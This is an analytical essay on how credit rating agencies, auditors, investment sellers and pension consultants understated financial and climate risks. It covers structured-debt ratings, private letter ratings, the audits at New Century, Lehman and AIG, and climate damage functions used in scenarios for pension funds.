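If agencies cater to issuers, they should cater most to those that bring them the most business. *Structured Debt Ratings* (Efing and Hau, 2015) measured how much securitisation business each issuer did with Moody's, S&P and Fitch between 1999 and 2011. The amounts varied a lot, and Bank of America, for instance, gave S&P 76% more business than it gave Fitch. The paper then tested whether agencies gave better ratings to the issuers that used them most.

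To compare whole deals, they converted each grade into the extra yield that investors typically demanded for it, and averaged these yields over the deal's tranches. A lower figure means better ratings. They also allowed for late payments in the pool, cash reserves, insurance and the fixed characteristics of each issuer. When shared business was one standard deviation higher, the figure was lower by 41% of the average. If the ratings on an average deal implied an extra yield of 1 percentage point, the ratings from a closer business partner would imply about 0.59 points. The effect was larger for complicated deals and during the boom of 2004 to 2006, and it appeared at all three agencies.

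The method detects only differences in how an agency treats its clients. It would miss an agency that inflated every client's ratings equally, so the study cannot measure the general level of inflation. It may also confuse ratings shopping with favouritism. An issuer will send more work to an agency that already rates its kind of deal favourably, and controlling for the issuer's fixed characteristics does not remove a preference specific to one issuer and one agency. The sample does not represent the American subprime market well, since 620 of its 672 deals were European and few were CDOs. The study is mainly valuable because it finds signs of favouritism outside the part of the market that failed worst.

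### Errors that the agencies shared

Benmelech and Dlugosz put less weight on ratings shopping, in which issuers seek out the most lenient agency. They studied 30,499 tranches that CDOs had bought as collateral, most of them mortgage securities. Tranches with only one rating were about 6 percentage points more likely to be downgraded by January 2008, as one would expect if issuers had shopped. But only 6% of the tranches had a single rating, while 59% had two and 27% had three, so shopping for one lenient agency could not have inflated most of these ratings.

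This result does not necessarily contradict the finding that CDOs with two ratings did worse, because one study examined the tranches inside CDOs and the other examined the tranches that CDOs sold. The data on the tranches inside CDOs also end before many of the downgrades. Even for those tranches, several ratings did not guarantee independent judgement, because an issuer could threaten to leave any of the agencies.

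Benmelech and Dlugosz suspect that a larger cause was reliance on models that underestimated how many borrowers a national downturn would hit at once. On average, 70% of a CDO's collateral was securities backed by home loans, and about three quarters dated from 2005 and 2006. Issuers built many similar CDOs to fit the same models, so each mistake in a model affected many deals.

The agencies' grades were very similar, with correlations between 0.96 and 0.98, but either shared ignorance or catering could explain this. The agencies' assumptions help distinguish the two explanations. If the agencies had merely shared a faulty view, their assumptions should have agreed as closely as their grades, but for CDOs the assumptions agreed less closely.

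Some specialists publicly criticised the industry's models years before the 2008 crisis. In 2003 Donald van Deventer and Kenji Imai warned that models used in the industry left out the link between economic shocks and defaults. Two years later, analysts at the bank Wachovia called S&P's assumption of no correlation between companies in different industries "outdated and implausible". Yet Deven Sharma, the president of S&P, told Congress in October 2008 that virtually no one had foreseen what was happening. Investors had been optimistic. According to research that Griffin and Tang cite, the prices of credit derivatives between 2003 and 2005 implied that CDO losses of 35% would occur once in 763 years.

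These critics were writing about company debt and did not predict the fall in house prices. Their warnings would have justified more caution about senior tranches, which might have meant refusing to give AAA at all, but they did not point to any particular lower grade. *When AAA Satisfies Nothing* (2026) asks whether agencies with perfect incentives could have made AAA structured debt as reliable as AAA company bonds, about 99.9% of which survive five years without default. When good and bad deals look alike at the time of rating, no one can sort them beyond a certain accuracy. If that accuracy was too low for AAA, changing who pays for ratings would not have made the grade reliable, though an honest agency could still have said that it did not know enough to award it.

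### What the agencies' files showed

The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined Moody's and S&P in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, using hundreds of thousands of internal documents and other records. It found that the agencies downgraded the vast majority of their AAA ratings on mortgage securities and CDOs to junk (below investment grade), including over 90% of those on subprime mortgage securities issued in 2006 and 2007. Large-scale downgrades began in July 2007, and the subcommittee's staff considered them the immediate trigger of the financial crisis. The agencies had kept giving top ratings for months after the housing market began to collapse, according to Insurance Journal (2011).

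The subcommittee blamed a combination of the drive for market share, pressure from investment banks, inaccurate models and too few staff. Its exhibits include agency documents on the worsening quality of subprime loans, chronic staff shortages and "grandfathering", the practice of applying a revised model to new securities but leaving old ratings alone. Both agencies tightened their mortgage models in 2006 but did not use the new versions to retest securities they had already rated. By delaying those retests, the agencies understated the risk of the older securities, since an agency that considers its old model too lenient has reason to doubt the ratings it produced.

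Personal messages are better known but weaker evidence, because each shows what one employee thought, possibly in a bad mood, and not what a rating committee believed. One analyst complained that her firm's model missed half the risk in a deal, and added that the firm would rate even a deal "structured by cows". Griffin and Tang point out that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, examined more than two million emails, of which only a handful were this embarrassing.

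Business interests had an official place in decisions about rating methods. In a 2004 memorandum quoted by Efing and Hau, S&P told staff to consult "Client Value Managers", who looked after commercial relationships, when discussing rating criteria. The Justice Department used the memorandum in its lawsuit against the agency. Consulting these managers would have let issuers' wishes influence the criteria, which could affect every deal. People responsible for keeping a client are unlikely to argue for a stricter standard, though asking clients for their views is not necessarily improper.

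Frank Raiter, who ran S&P's mortgage rating group until 2005, blames several factors for the agencies' failure to assess new mortgage products. The first he lists in his statement to the subcommittee, *Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter* (2010), is weak oversight by the SEC.

### Advice to buyers who could not check it

Unlike large banks and insurers, most school districts and local councils could not have built their own models of structured debt, and they depended on the firm selling it to explain the risk.

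In 2006 the American brokerage Stifel, Nicolaus & Co. sold five Wisconsin school districts a plan to help pay for retired employees' benefits. The districts used trusts to invest $200 million in notes linked to synthetic CDOs, which hold credit derivatives instead of loans. Investors in such a CDO lose money if enough of the companies named in the derivatives default. The districts put in about $37 million and the trusts borrowed the rest. Stifel told the districts that it would take "15 Enrons" for the investment to fail. The investment failed, and the districts lost their money. The SEC sued Stifel in 2011, and the firm admitted wrongdoing in a 2016 settlement.

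The phrase made the danger easy to picture and to underestimate. Enron collapsed because of a major fraud at one company, and fifteen separate frauds on that scale would be very unlikely. But a recession can weaken many companies at the same time. The comparison therefore encouraged the districts to think of defaults as independent, the assumption that makes the senior tranche in the earlier example look thousands of times safer than it is.

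It also left out the borrowing. With $163 million of debt against $200 million of notes, a fall of less than a fifth in the notes' value would wipe out the districts' entire investment. Stifel could have explained this part of the risk with simple arithmetic, without any theory of correlation.

Grange Securities, an Australian dealer, sold synthetic CDOs to local councils that wanted a safe place for their spare cash. The American bank Lehman Brothers bought Grange in 2007 and renamed it Lehman Brothers Australia. After the CDOs lost much of their value, three councils sued on behalf of a larger group of investors. In *Wingecarribee Shire Council v Lehman Brothers Australia* (2012), the Federal Court of Australia held that Grange had been negligent, misled the councils and breached its fiduciary duty to put their interests first.

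Grange's defence was weak partly because it had presented itself as an expert adviser to councils whose staff did not understand the products, while earning money from each sale. The CDOs' high credit ratings also made them look suitable for cautious investors. If Grange relied on those ratings, its advice was much less independent of them than a council might have thought.

Advice should be judged by what was known at the time, and the Grange and Stifel cases allow this better than the record of downgrades alone, because a court examined Grange's conduct in detail and Stifel admitted its own. Neither case shows how often sellers misled their clients, since investors do not sue over advice that turned out well. Both cases do show an incentive that most insurance brokers lack, because a dealer has to make an investment's risk look acceptable in order to sell it.

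### Private ratings of private credit

Private credit, a new market, offers a test of whether the pattern has survived the crisis and the rating reforms that followed. It consists of loans and bonds that companies place directly with a few investors. American life insurers buy a lot of it, often with a private letter rating, which the agency shows only to the party that pays for it and, in recent years, to the insurers' regulators. Drexler and Polacek (2026), in *Market Knows Best*, put insurers' holdings with such ratings at $478 billion in 2025, or 8% of their general investments, after tenfold growth since 2017.

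Drexler and Polacek describe these ratings as paid for by investors. Investors normally want to know about bad risks, so this should remove the conflict of interest that arises when issuers pay. But regulators use credit ratings to decide how much capital an insurer must hold against possible losses, so a higher rating saves the insurer money even if the bond is no safer.

A reform in 2021 made such savings more valuable. Before it, an insurer's basic capital charge on $100 million of bonds was $390,000 whether they were rated AAA or A−, six steps lower. It is now $160,000 for AAA and $1.02 million for A−. Gschossmann, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit*, found that insurers hit harder by the reform bought more privately rated bonds afterwards. Across the industry, the share of bonds with private ratings rose from about 5% at the end of 2020 to 10.4% at the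 end of 2024.

To test whether private ratings were inflated, they compared bonds issued by the same company in the same quarter. After allowing for differences in terms, privately rated bonds had capital charges about 1.9 percentage points lower than publicly rated ones. They also yielded about 0.95 percentage points more than publicly rated bonds with the same rating, which suggests buyers saw more risk in them. Correcting for the inflated ratings removed about half of the apparent fall in risk produced by the reform.

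Higher yields do not prove that a rating is wrong, because investors also want compensation for owning a bond that is hard to sell. Drexler and Polacek separated these two explanations by looking at actual defaults between 2020 and 2025. For a given rating, privately rated bonds had an extra default risk of 0.5%, equivalent to an error of one notch (one step on the rating scale). Among investment-grade bonds, the gap was 1.3%, or three notches. They conclude that a substantial part of what looks like rating inflation is explained by the bonds being hard to sell. Even three notches is far less than the drop from AAA to BBB that Griffin and Tang estimated for CDOs.

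Xuelin Li, Simon Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi of Columbia Business School looked instead at whether the insurer later wrote down the bond's value in its accounts. Institutional Investor reports that privately rated bonds were twice as likely to be written down as public bonds with the same rating, yet agencies downgraded them less often. Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026), who work for the rating agency KBRA, object that a write-down is not a default and that the Columbia study counts small and large write-downs equally. They add that correcting the ratings would require only about $4 billion of extra capital, or 0.5% of the industry's capital.

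KBRA sells private ratings and so has an interest in defending them, but the objections are reasonable. Cox and colleagues also note that the Columbia results are strongest for bonds below investment grade, which make up about a tenth of the private ratings. Drexler and Polacek, however, found the larger default gap among investment-grade bonds. The studies found errors in the same direction but differ on where the error is largest.

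An earlier comparison by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which coordinates American insurance regulation, had a more dramatic result. Of 109 securities that had moved from an assessment by NAIC staff to a private rating, about 97% received a better grade, and the average gain was 2.74 notches, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Private Asset Graders Might Be Easy Graders* (2024). The NAIC retracted the study after industry protests, and KBRA pointed out that insurers held 8,152 privately rated securities in all. The sample was also far from random, because an insurer has little reason to move a bond unless it expects a better grade. The result is therefore weak evidence about private ratings in general, but it is consistent with opinion shopping.

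Small agencies issue most private credit ratings. Specialised firms rated about 7,000 private securities in 2023, up from roughly 2,000 in 2019, while the three largest agencies stayed at around 1,000, according to International Monetary Fund figures cited by Institutional Investor. Stenlund (2026) reports in *Kreditvärdering växer snabbt under boomen* that Egan-Jones, one of the specialists, issued more than 3,200 private ratings in 2025 with about 25 analysts. That is about 128 ratings per analyst, or one every two working days. This pace leaves little time to study an unusual loan, though it does not mean the ratings are wrong.

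Egan-Jones once served as an example of the benefits of having investors pay for ratings. Griffin and colleagues cite a 2012 study that found its investor-paid ratings better. Gschossmann and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found its ratings more biased towards optimism. The studies may not be comparable, but a change in what investors want could explain both results. An insurer trying to reduce its capital charge wants a high grade, rather than the accurate warning an investor wants when choosing bonds.

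So far there is little sign that private credit has made insurers fail. *Private Credit and Insurance Regulation* (2026), from the International Center for Law & Economics, an American think tank, estimated each life insurer's chance of insolvency from its finances and the record of past failures, and found no higher chance among insurers with more private credit. This is a useful check on the more alarming accounts, but the estimate depends partly on financial ratios, which would look too healthy if the insurer's assets were riskier than their ratings implied. The default data are also recent and don't cover a slump like that of 2008, so they can't show how many of these borrowers would fail together in one.

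## What auditors report and what they leave out

An audit opinion, unlike a credit rating, concerns a company's accounts and not its chance of failing. A company can therefore take reckless risks and still deserve a clean opinion if its accounts describe its position correctly. Readers can easily expect an opinion to cover more than the accounts. When subprime lenders collapsed, the New York Times likened an auditor's approval to a rating agency's, according to *New Century Financial Corporation*, a textbook case about one of those lenders.

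### What a clean opinion covers

An auditor looks for material misstatements. An error or omission is material if it would probably change or influence the judgement of a reasonable person relying on the accounts. Valukas (2010), in *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner*, applied this test to the audit of Lehman Brothers after the bank failed in 2008. Materiality depends on context as well as size, so a small error can be material if it turns a loss into a profit.

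Accounts can leave out a large risk without any misstatement. Suppose an uninsured factory has a 1% chance each year of a flood that would cost £500 million. The expected loss is £5 million a year, but the company normally records nothing until a flood happens, because before then it has lost no property and owes nobody money for flood damage. The auditor can agree with the 1% estimate and still sign the accounts. The company may describe the danger elsewhere in its annual report, but American auditors only have to read those pages for inconsistencies with the accounts and for obvious errors.

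In this example the auditor has not understated the flood risk, because the opinion never covered it. A reader who takes the clean opinion as a sign that the factory is safe will still underestimate the danger.

Two parts of an audit report come closer to discussing risk. In a going-concern warning, the auditor reports serious doubt about whether the company can stay in business, usually over the next year. A critical audit matter, called a key audit matter outside the United States, is an issue the auditor found especially difficult to judge. The American version must relate to something material in the accounts, so a risk that the accounts do not have to mention cannot qualify, however serious. American auditors began reporting these matters only in 2019, long after the audits described below.

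### Missed failures and false alarms

Going-concern warnings are the closest thing to a forecast that auditors give, and researchers have checked them against later bankruptcies. Elizabeth Carson and colleagues reviewed this research in 2013 and found that roughly half of the American companies that went bankrupt had received a warning in their last audit report. Most companies that received a warning survived the following year.

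Auditors could miss fewer failures by warning about more companies, but they would also raise more false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 struggling companies will fail within a year, and auditors warn about 125 companies, including 25 of the 50 that will fail. They miss half the failures, and 100 of their warnings are false alarms. To catch 15 more failures, they have to warn about companies with weaker signs of trouble. If one in ten of those companies fails, the auditors need 150 more warnings, and false alarms rise from 100 to 235.

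A false alarm can harm a sound company because lenders may refuse to renew its loans after reading the warning. A bank that borrows overnight could fail because of the warning itself. Auditors therefore have a legitimate reason to hesitate, as well as a commercial one, since a warning may lose them the client. The missed failures alone cannot show which reason matters more.

Lehman and the insurer AIG collapsed less than a year after the date of their last audited accounts, which carried no going-concern warning. The mortgage lender New Century went bankrupt 15 months after the end of the last year covered by its published audited accounts. Investigators later examined what the auditors of all three companies had known, and their findings are better evidence of understatement than the missing warnings.

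### KPMG at New Century

New Century was once the second-largest subprime lender in the United States. It sold loans to investors but had to buy some of them back if they went bad, so it kept a reserve to cover the cost. Accounting rules required the company to estimate this reserve, and its auditor, KPMG, had to judge whether the estimate was reasonable.

Michael Missal, the examiner appointed in New Century's bankruptcy, found that the reserve was much too low. The company reported a profit of $63.5 million for the third quarter of 2006 when it should have reported a loss, according to The D&O Diary's *New Century examiner's report faults KPMG, company officials* (2008). For the previous quarter, it reported an 8% rise in earnings per share when it should have reported a fall of at least 40%.

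Missal found that KPMG staff suggested a new way to calculate the reserve, which broke the accounting rules and made the shortfall worse (Beck, *KPMG allowed fraud at New Century, report says*). The audit team also resisted or ignored valid advice from specialists. Missal told a reporter that he had seen emails in which a KPMG partner worried that the client might replace the firm (Calculated Risk, *New Century's improper accounting*, 2008). These emails show that the partner felt commercial pressure, but not that it caused any particular decision.

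Taj Bindra, who joined New Century as finance chief in November 2006, did question the reserve. Missal said in *New Century Double Trouble* (2008) that Bindra asked why it was so low, which led the company to review its method. In February 2007 New Century announced that it would correct its accounts for the first three quarters of 2006, and less than two months later it filed for bankruptcy.

KPMG strongly disagreed with the examiner. When the bankruptcy trustee later sued the firm, it replied that this was "a business failure, not an accounting issue", according to ProPublica's *Audit checks uncover weakness in lender loss reserves*. Investors had relied on reported profits that were wrong, though KPMG may be right about why New Century failed, since a larger reserve would not have made its borrowers repay. The examiner did not find enough evidence that the company had manipulated its earnings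 on purpose, though some news reports used the word "fraud". The errors did, however, almost always increase profit.

Investors who had sued New Century's executives, its underwriters and KPMG settled in 2010 for about $125 million in total, according to the investors' law firm, BLB&G (*In re New Century Securities Litigation*). The U.S. District Court's *KPMG Final Judgment and Order of Dismissal with Prejudice* ended the claims against KPMG and bars the investors from bringing them again.

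### Ernst & Young at Lehman Brothers

Lehman's accounts made the bank look less indebted than it was. Banks often raise cash through a repurchase agreement, or repo, in which they hand over securities and promise to buy them back a few days later. This is effectively a loan, so the securities normally stay on the bank's balance sheet. In a version called Repo 105, Lehman recorded the deal as a sale because it handed over at least $105 of securities for every $100 of cash, a larger margin than in an ordinary repo.

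Suppose a bank has $400 billion of assets and $25 billion of shareholders' money, so its leverage ratio is 16. Just before the quarter ends, it "sells" $50 billion of securities and uses the cash to pay off other debts. It reports $350 billion of assets and a ratio of 14. A few days later, it borrows again to buy the securities back, and its ratio returns to 16.

Lehman used Repo 105 for $38.6 billion of securities at the end of 2007, then for $49.1 billion and $50.4 billion in the next two quarters. Investors were pressing banks to cut their leverage at the time. Lehman told them it was doing so by selling assets and never disclosed its use of Repo 105.

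Valukas, whom the bankruptcy court appointed to investigate, traced what Ernst & Young knew:

- The firm had known about the Repo 105 policy since around 2001. It agreed with Lehman's reading of the accounting rule, but its lead partner described this review as purely "theoretical", because the firm did not test the deals themselves.
- In August and November 2007, Lehman gave the auditors a document that put Repo 105 at $29.3 billion at the end of that February. The lead partner did not know whether anyone had asked for newer figures.
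- On 12 June 2008 Matthew Lee, a senior finance executive at Lehman, told two Ernst & Young partners that the bank had moved $50 billion off its balance sheet at the end of the quarter. One partner's notes record this. The lead partner said he did not remember it.
- The next day, the lead partner met the board's audit committee, which had asked to hear about every allegation Lee made. He did not mention Repo 105, nor did he do so at two more meetings in July.
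- On 10 July Ernst & Young issued a clean report on the quarterly accounts. Lehman went bankrupt on 15 September.

The firm's lead partner said that an audit did not require it to consider the volume or timing of these deals. That is hard to accept, because the firm recorded in its own papers that Lehman treated anything that moved its net leverage ratio by 0.1, or about $1.8 billion, as material. Repo 105 moved the ratio by about two points, roughly twenty times that threshold. Materiality was still open to some dispute. One Lehman director told Valukas that he did not consider $50 billion of these deals significant, while another thought that the volume required disclosure to the audit committee.

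Ernst & Young publicly defended Lehman's 2007 accounts, the last it had audited, as fairly presented under American accounting rules (Accountancy Age's *E&Y "negligent" in Lehman audits, report claims*). Valukas did not decide whether the rules allowed Lehman to treat the deals as sales. He thought the accounts could mislead investors either way, partly because the notes described repos as borrowing. He concluded that there was enough evidence to bring malpractice claims against the firm, but he did not find it liable and acknowledged that it might have valid defences.

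New York sued Ernst & Young in December 2010, seeking at least $150 million in fees the firm had earned from Lehman since 2001 (Barr, *Cuomo sues Ernst & Young*, 2010). The firm settled in 2015 for $10 million, after agreeing to pay investors $99 million in a separate case (Fortune, *Ernst & Young settles with NY for $10 million over Lehman auditing*, 2015), so the two payments together were less than the fees.

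By June 2008, Ernst & Young had information that made Lehman's reported leverage look misleading, and it withheld that information from the directors who had asked for it. The omission understated the risk, whether or not accounting rules allowed the sale treatment.

### PricewaterhouseCoopers at AIG

AIG's auditor raised a problem before the collapse. A unit of AIG had sold credit default swaps, a form of insurance against default, on the top layers of CDOs. As the mortgage market fell, AIG had to estimate its losses on these swaps. On 29 November 2007, PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) told AIG's chief executive, Martin Sullivan, that the company might have a material weakness in how it managed the risk from the swaps. A material weakness is a flaw in a company's controls serious enough that a material misstatement in its accounts could go undetected.

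Six days later Sullivan told investors that AIG was confident in its valuations. *Oversight Committee Holds Hearing on the Causes and Effects* (2008), from Speaker Emerita Pelosi's office, presents the two statements together. At the same investor meeting, Joseph Cassano, the head of the unit, put the loss at about $1.5 billion. He did not explain that adjustments in AIG's favour had reduced this figure from $5.9 billion, according to *AIG Statement Summary* (2010), a document from the official inquiry into the financial crisis.

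The public learned of PwC's concern on 11 February 2008, when AIG announced that it would drop the largest adjustment and that its auditor had found a material weakness. The share price fell 11.7%. By the end of the month, AIG's estimate of the loss had risen to $11.1 billion. In March PwC told the board's audit committee that the root cause was that AIG's risk managers lacked proper access to the unit. The government rescued the company in September.

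PwC gave a very large client an unwelcome opinion seven months before the rescue, which counts against the idea that auditors simply tell clients what they want to hear. Its record is less clear for the ten weeks between the private warning and the announcement. According to a PwC working paper, AIG's senior managers apparently did not know about the adjustments until early February. Cassano said he had told both them and PwC about the largest one before the investor meeting. PwC's notes from 29 November partly support him, because they record him saying that AIG still needed to measure the price gap behind that adjustment and that the gap could be as much as 10%. If PwC understood the effect of this, it knew that the $1.5 billion estimate depended on a large and uncertain adjustment that investors had not heard about.

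The warning was also about how AIG measured its losses, and meant that investors should not trust the company's estimate. It did not cover the risk that AIG might run out of cash when the buyers of its swaps demanded collateral, which is largely what happened in September.

A judge dismissed the investors' claims against PwC in 2013, as PwC's lawyers explain in Cravath's *PwC Dismissed from AIG Securities Litigation* (2013). The judge treated an audit opinion as a statement of opinion, so the investors had to allege that PwC did not honestly believe it, but they had chosen not to allege fraud. PwC still paid $10.5 million when AIG settled the same case for $960 million, according to PropertyCasualty360's *AIG wins court approval of $970.5M settlement* (2015). A larger payment of $97.5 million, which Insurance Journal reported in 2008, was for a lawsuit that began in 2004 and was unrelated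 to the mortgage crisis.

Court outcomes are a poor guide to whether auditors understated a risk. Firms often settle to avoid the cost of a trial, and under the rule applied to PwC an honest auditor can win even if its opinion was wrong.

### Climate change in audited accounts

Lehman and New Century had to report the items that went wrong in their accounts. Climate change is a harder case because much of the possible damage lies far in the future, and accounting rules do not require companies to report a total for it. But some figures that companies must report already depend on climate change. For example, an oil company's estimate of what its fields are worth depends on how much oil people will buy in 2040.

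Carbon Tracker, a think tank that studies the financial effects of moving away from fossil fuels, has checked whether companies and their auditors explain how they dealt with this. Its first study, *Flying Blind* (Davidson, 2021), covered the 2020 accounts of 107 listed companies in industries such as oil, cement, transport and power. Most were targets of Climate Action 100+, an investor group that presses large polluters to change. More than 70% of the companies, and most of their auditors, did not fully account for climate risks, according to PRI, an investor network that helped coordinate the study.

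The 2022 edition scored 134 companies on seven criteria, including whether a company disclosed the climate-related figures it had assumed, whether its auditor explained how it had checked those figures, and whether the accounts were consistent with reaching net-zero emissions by 2050. Carbon Tracker found that 98% of the companies gave too little evidence that their accounts included the effects of climate change, and that none met every criterion. Carbon Tracker had changed its method, so the rise from 70% to 98% does not mean that reporting got worse. Barbara Davidson, who led the work, noted some improvements, as Common Dreams (2022) reported.

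The latest edition focuses on auditors. Only 2% to 4% of the 140 audit reports it covers, for the financial years 2022 and 2023, addressed climate and energy risks, according to Rinnovabili's *Opaque sustainability audits*. ClientEarth, an environmental law charity, reached a similar conclusion about large British companies in 2021.

These results measure disclosure, not accuracy. An auditor may have checked an oil company's price forecast thoroughly without mentioning climate change in the report. Some of Carbon Tracker's criteria also cover information that investors have requested but the accounting standards don't require. A company can therefore fail the test without breaking a rule or misstating anything. However, Carbon Tracker chose companies that are among the world's largest emitters, so climate change is probably material to nearly all of them.

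### Estimates that companies do not have to make

Auditors can reply that they check the estimates a company makes and cannot audit an estimate it has no duty to make. This is right for some risks. If no rule requires a company to estimate what storms will cost it in 2060, the auditor has no figure to test. An auditor who supplied one would be doing the company's job and then auditing its own work.

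The reply does not apply to estimates that the rules already require. Suppose a company buys a power station for £900 million and spreads the cost over 30 years, deducting £30 million a year from profit. If it plans to close the station after 15 years to meet a climate target, it should deduct £60 million a year. The auditor already has to check the station's expected life, so asking about the target requires no new kind of estimate. Fisher writes in *Climate-related reporting falls short* that three of the four global bodies that set accounting and auditing standards had clarified, before the first Carbon Tracker study, that companies and auditors should consider climate change.

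A mismatch between a company's target and its accounts is not always an error, because the accounts should reflect what the company expects to happen, and it may not expect to meet the target. Shareholders would probably want to know if it doesn't, and an auditor who notices the mismatch can ask the company to explain it.

How much companies and auditors tell investors also seems to depend on the country in which the company reports. Carbon Tracker compared 97 companies in Australia, the European Union, Japan, Britain and the United States, and found large differences. Four global firms audit most of the large emitters in its studies, and we would expect them to say equally little everywhere if the only obstacle were the difficulty of auditing climate change. Carbon Tracker attributes much of the difference to regulators. Stricter supervision may well explain it, but so might local disclosure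 rules, the mix of industries in each country or the risk of being sued.

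## Climate scenarios that consultants gave to pension funds

Companies' accounts contain no total for climate damage, but pension trustees need some idea of how climate change could affect their investments because they will owe pensions for decades. Large British schemes have had to report on climate risk since October 2021, according to Rebonato's *Portfolio Losses from Climate Damages* (2023), and the reporting framework expects them to consider several scenarios. A scenario describes what would happen under a given amount of warming, but not how likely it is.

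Few trustees can estimate the investment losses that a given amount of warming would cause, so they ask a consultant, who relies on formulas from academic economists. If a formula leaves out much of the damage, the trustees will receive an estimate that is too low, even if everyone who uses the formula is honest and competent.

### From warming to investment returns

A damage function is a formula that turns a rise in global temperature into a loss of economic output. The best-known is in DICE, a model of the climate and the economy that the American economist William Nordhaus developed in the early 1990s. In an earlier version of DICE, the share of world output lost is 0.00236 times the square of the warming in degrees Celsius. Warming of 4°C therefore reduces output by 0.00236 × 16, or about 3.8%.

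This loss is small beside decades of growth. An economy that grows by 2% a year for 80 years ends up 4.88 times its original size. Taking off 3.8% leaves 4.69 times, the same as growing by 1.95% a year. The economy reaches 4.88 times about two years late.

The consultant then converts lower output into lower returns. Over a century, the dividends from a broad mix of shares should grow about as fast as the economy. If share values followed output, the loss in this example would reduce annual returns by about 0.05 percentage points. Consultants usually estimate a separate effect for each type of asset, then combine the effects according to what the fund owns.

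The formula makes the 4°C figure look better supported than it is. The figure comes from extending a curve that was fitted only to estimates for warming of 3°C or less. *Loading the DICE against pension funds* (Keen, 2023), a report for Carbon Tracker, lists the 13 estimates to which Nordhaus fitted the 2013 version of DICE. Nine are for warming of 2.5°C, two for 3°C and two for 1°C. They range from a gain of 2.5% of output to a loss of 4.8%.

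Damage functions that give nearly the same losses at low temperatures can give very different losses at high ones. The economist Martin Weitzman proposed a function in which the world loses half its output at 6°C of warming. The table, in which T is the warming, compares his function with the past version of DICE and with the 2023 version by Lint Barrage and Nordhaus.

| Damage function | 2°C | 3°C | 4°C | 6°C |
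|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICE, past version (0.00236 × T²) | 0.9% | 2.1% | 3.8% | 8.5% |
| DICE, 2023 version (0.003467 × T²) | 1.4% | 3.1% | 5.5% | 12.5% |
| Weitzman | 1.0% | 2.9% | 8.9% | 50% |

Riccardo Rebonato, a finance professor at the French business school EDHEC, points out that Nordhaus designed DICE to find the best pace at which to cut emissions, and the best pace avoids very high temperatures. When Rebonato ran the 2013 version, almost all the temperatures it tested were between 1.3°C and 3.9°C. A consultant who uses the same formula for a world that has failed to cut emissions is working at or beyond the edge of that range.

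### What the formulas leave out

Some early estimates assumed that most of the economy was safe because it operates indoors. In 1991 Nordhaus classed 87% of the American economy, including manufacturing, finance and most services, as negligibly affected by climate change. But a bank can lose money when its borrowers' houses flood, even if its own offices are unaffected.

Other estimates compare warm and cold places today. Richard Tol, a prominent climate economist, has argued that climate cannot matter much to income because Alaska and Maryland are about equally rich. Keen objects that cold regions can now trade with temperate and hot ones, while a hotter world will have no cooler world to trade with. The comparison also cannot show what would happen in a climate that no region has yet experienced.

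The main examples of such a change are tipping points, thresholds beyond which part of the climate system keeps changing by itself, as when melting ice exposes dark water that absorbs more heat. One possible tipping point is the collapse of the AMOC, the Atlantic current that keeps northern Europe warm. A study for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found that losing the current in a world 2.5°C warmer would cut the share of land suitable for wheat from 20% to 7%. An economic study, which assumed that rainfall would change in step with temperature, found that a slowdown of the current would raise global income by up to 1.3% because it offsets some of the warming.

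Economists have since tried to add tipping points to their estimates. Simon Dietz and colleagues estimated in 2021 that eight tipping points together would reduce consumption by about 1% at 3°C of warming and 1.4% at 6°C. The 2023 version of DICE includes that extra 1% at 3°C. Keen finds these figures absurdly low because the eight include the death of much of the Amazon rainforest and the disintegration of the Greenland ice sheet. Dietz and colleagues replied that the estimates were informative, though probably a lower bound. A lower bound is useful in research, but it understates the risk if consultants present it to trustees as the expected loss.

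Models used in finance often also omit sea-level rise, heat stress, civil unrest and forced mass migration, according to the University of Exeter's *Climate scenario models in financial services significantly underestimate climate risk*. The omissions vary by model. The 2013 version of DICE added a quarter to its damage estimate as a rough allowance for what it left out.

Keen also fitted three curves to American data on weather disasters that cost at least $1 billion each. All three fitted the data equally well up to about 1°C of warming. Beyond that, a curve like the one in DICE implied modest losses at 6°C, while one alternative implied the loss of the whole economy at 3.3°C and the other by 5°C. Disaster costs also rise when people build more houses on coasts and flood plains, so these data are a poor guide to the effect of warming alone. Keen does not recommend any of the curves, but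 they show that past losses are not enough to determine which shape is right. A consultant who reports only one curve therefore leaves out most of the uncertainty.

### The figures that pension funds received

Academic economists were directly involved in the first major climate scenarios for investors. The Grantham Research Institute at the London School of Economics contributed to Mercer's *Climate Change Scenarios*, a 2011 report whose sponsors included large pension funds such as CalPERS in California. According to Keen, the report's worst scenario had 3°C of warming by 2050 and a cost of 0.5% of world output. The estimated damage in the United States rounded to zero.

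Carbon Tracker sent freedom of information requests to the pension funds of British local authorities to find out what advice each had received. Keen estimates from the replies and published reports that Mercer advised about 38 funds and pools of funds, Hymans Robertson about 33 and Aon about 16. The table shows some of the results that Keen and Carbon Tracker attribute to consultants. The funding level is a fund's assets as a share of the pensions it owes.

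| Fund | Consultant | Scenario | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shropshire, 2020 report | Mercer | 4°C by 2100 | Returns 0.06% a year lower until 2030 |
| HESTA (Australia), 2021 report | Mercer | 4°C by 2100 | Portfolio 17% smaller than without warming |
| Hampshire | Aon | 3–4°C, disorderly transition | Funding level 35% lower by 2042 |
| Cardiff | Aon | 3–4°C, disorderly transition | Funding level 55% lower by 2042 |

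Aon's figures are evidence against the claim that consultants reassured everyone, because a fund that loses a third or a half of its funding level within 20 years is in serious trouble. Keen thinks that even these estimated losses are probably too low, because Aon drew on the same economic research, and asks why two councils with the same consultant received such different answers. Aon's results cannot be compared directly with Mercer's, because a disorderly transition includes losses from sudden changes in climate policy as well as from the weather.

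The replies contain much less information about Hymans Robertson. Many of its clients refused to release correspondence, usually citing commercial secrecy, and several said they had not had any climate scenarios modelled. The replies therefore don't support a claim that its estimates were too low.

Shropshire's 0.06% covers only the years to 2030, which makes it less surprising. The world will be about equally warm by then whether it is heading for 2°C or 4°C in 2100. A fund could still lose money before the climate damage occurs if investors came to expect it and share prices fell. Rebonato argues that trustees should have heard about this risk.

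Longer forecasts can also look harmless when consultants express them as annual returns. Rebonato quotes a figure from Mercer's 2019 report, *Investing in a Time of Climate Change: The Sequel*, which put the effect of 4°C of warming on a growth portfolio at −0.18% a year until 2100. Over 80 years, that makes the portfolio about 13% smaller. HESTA's 17% loss is about 0.23% a year, so the two losses are similar, but trustees would probably worry much more about a 17% loss than about −0.18% a year.

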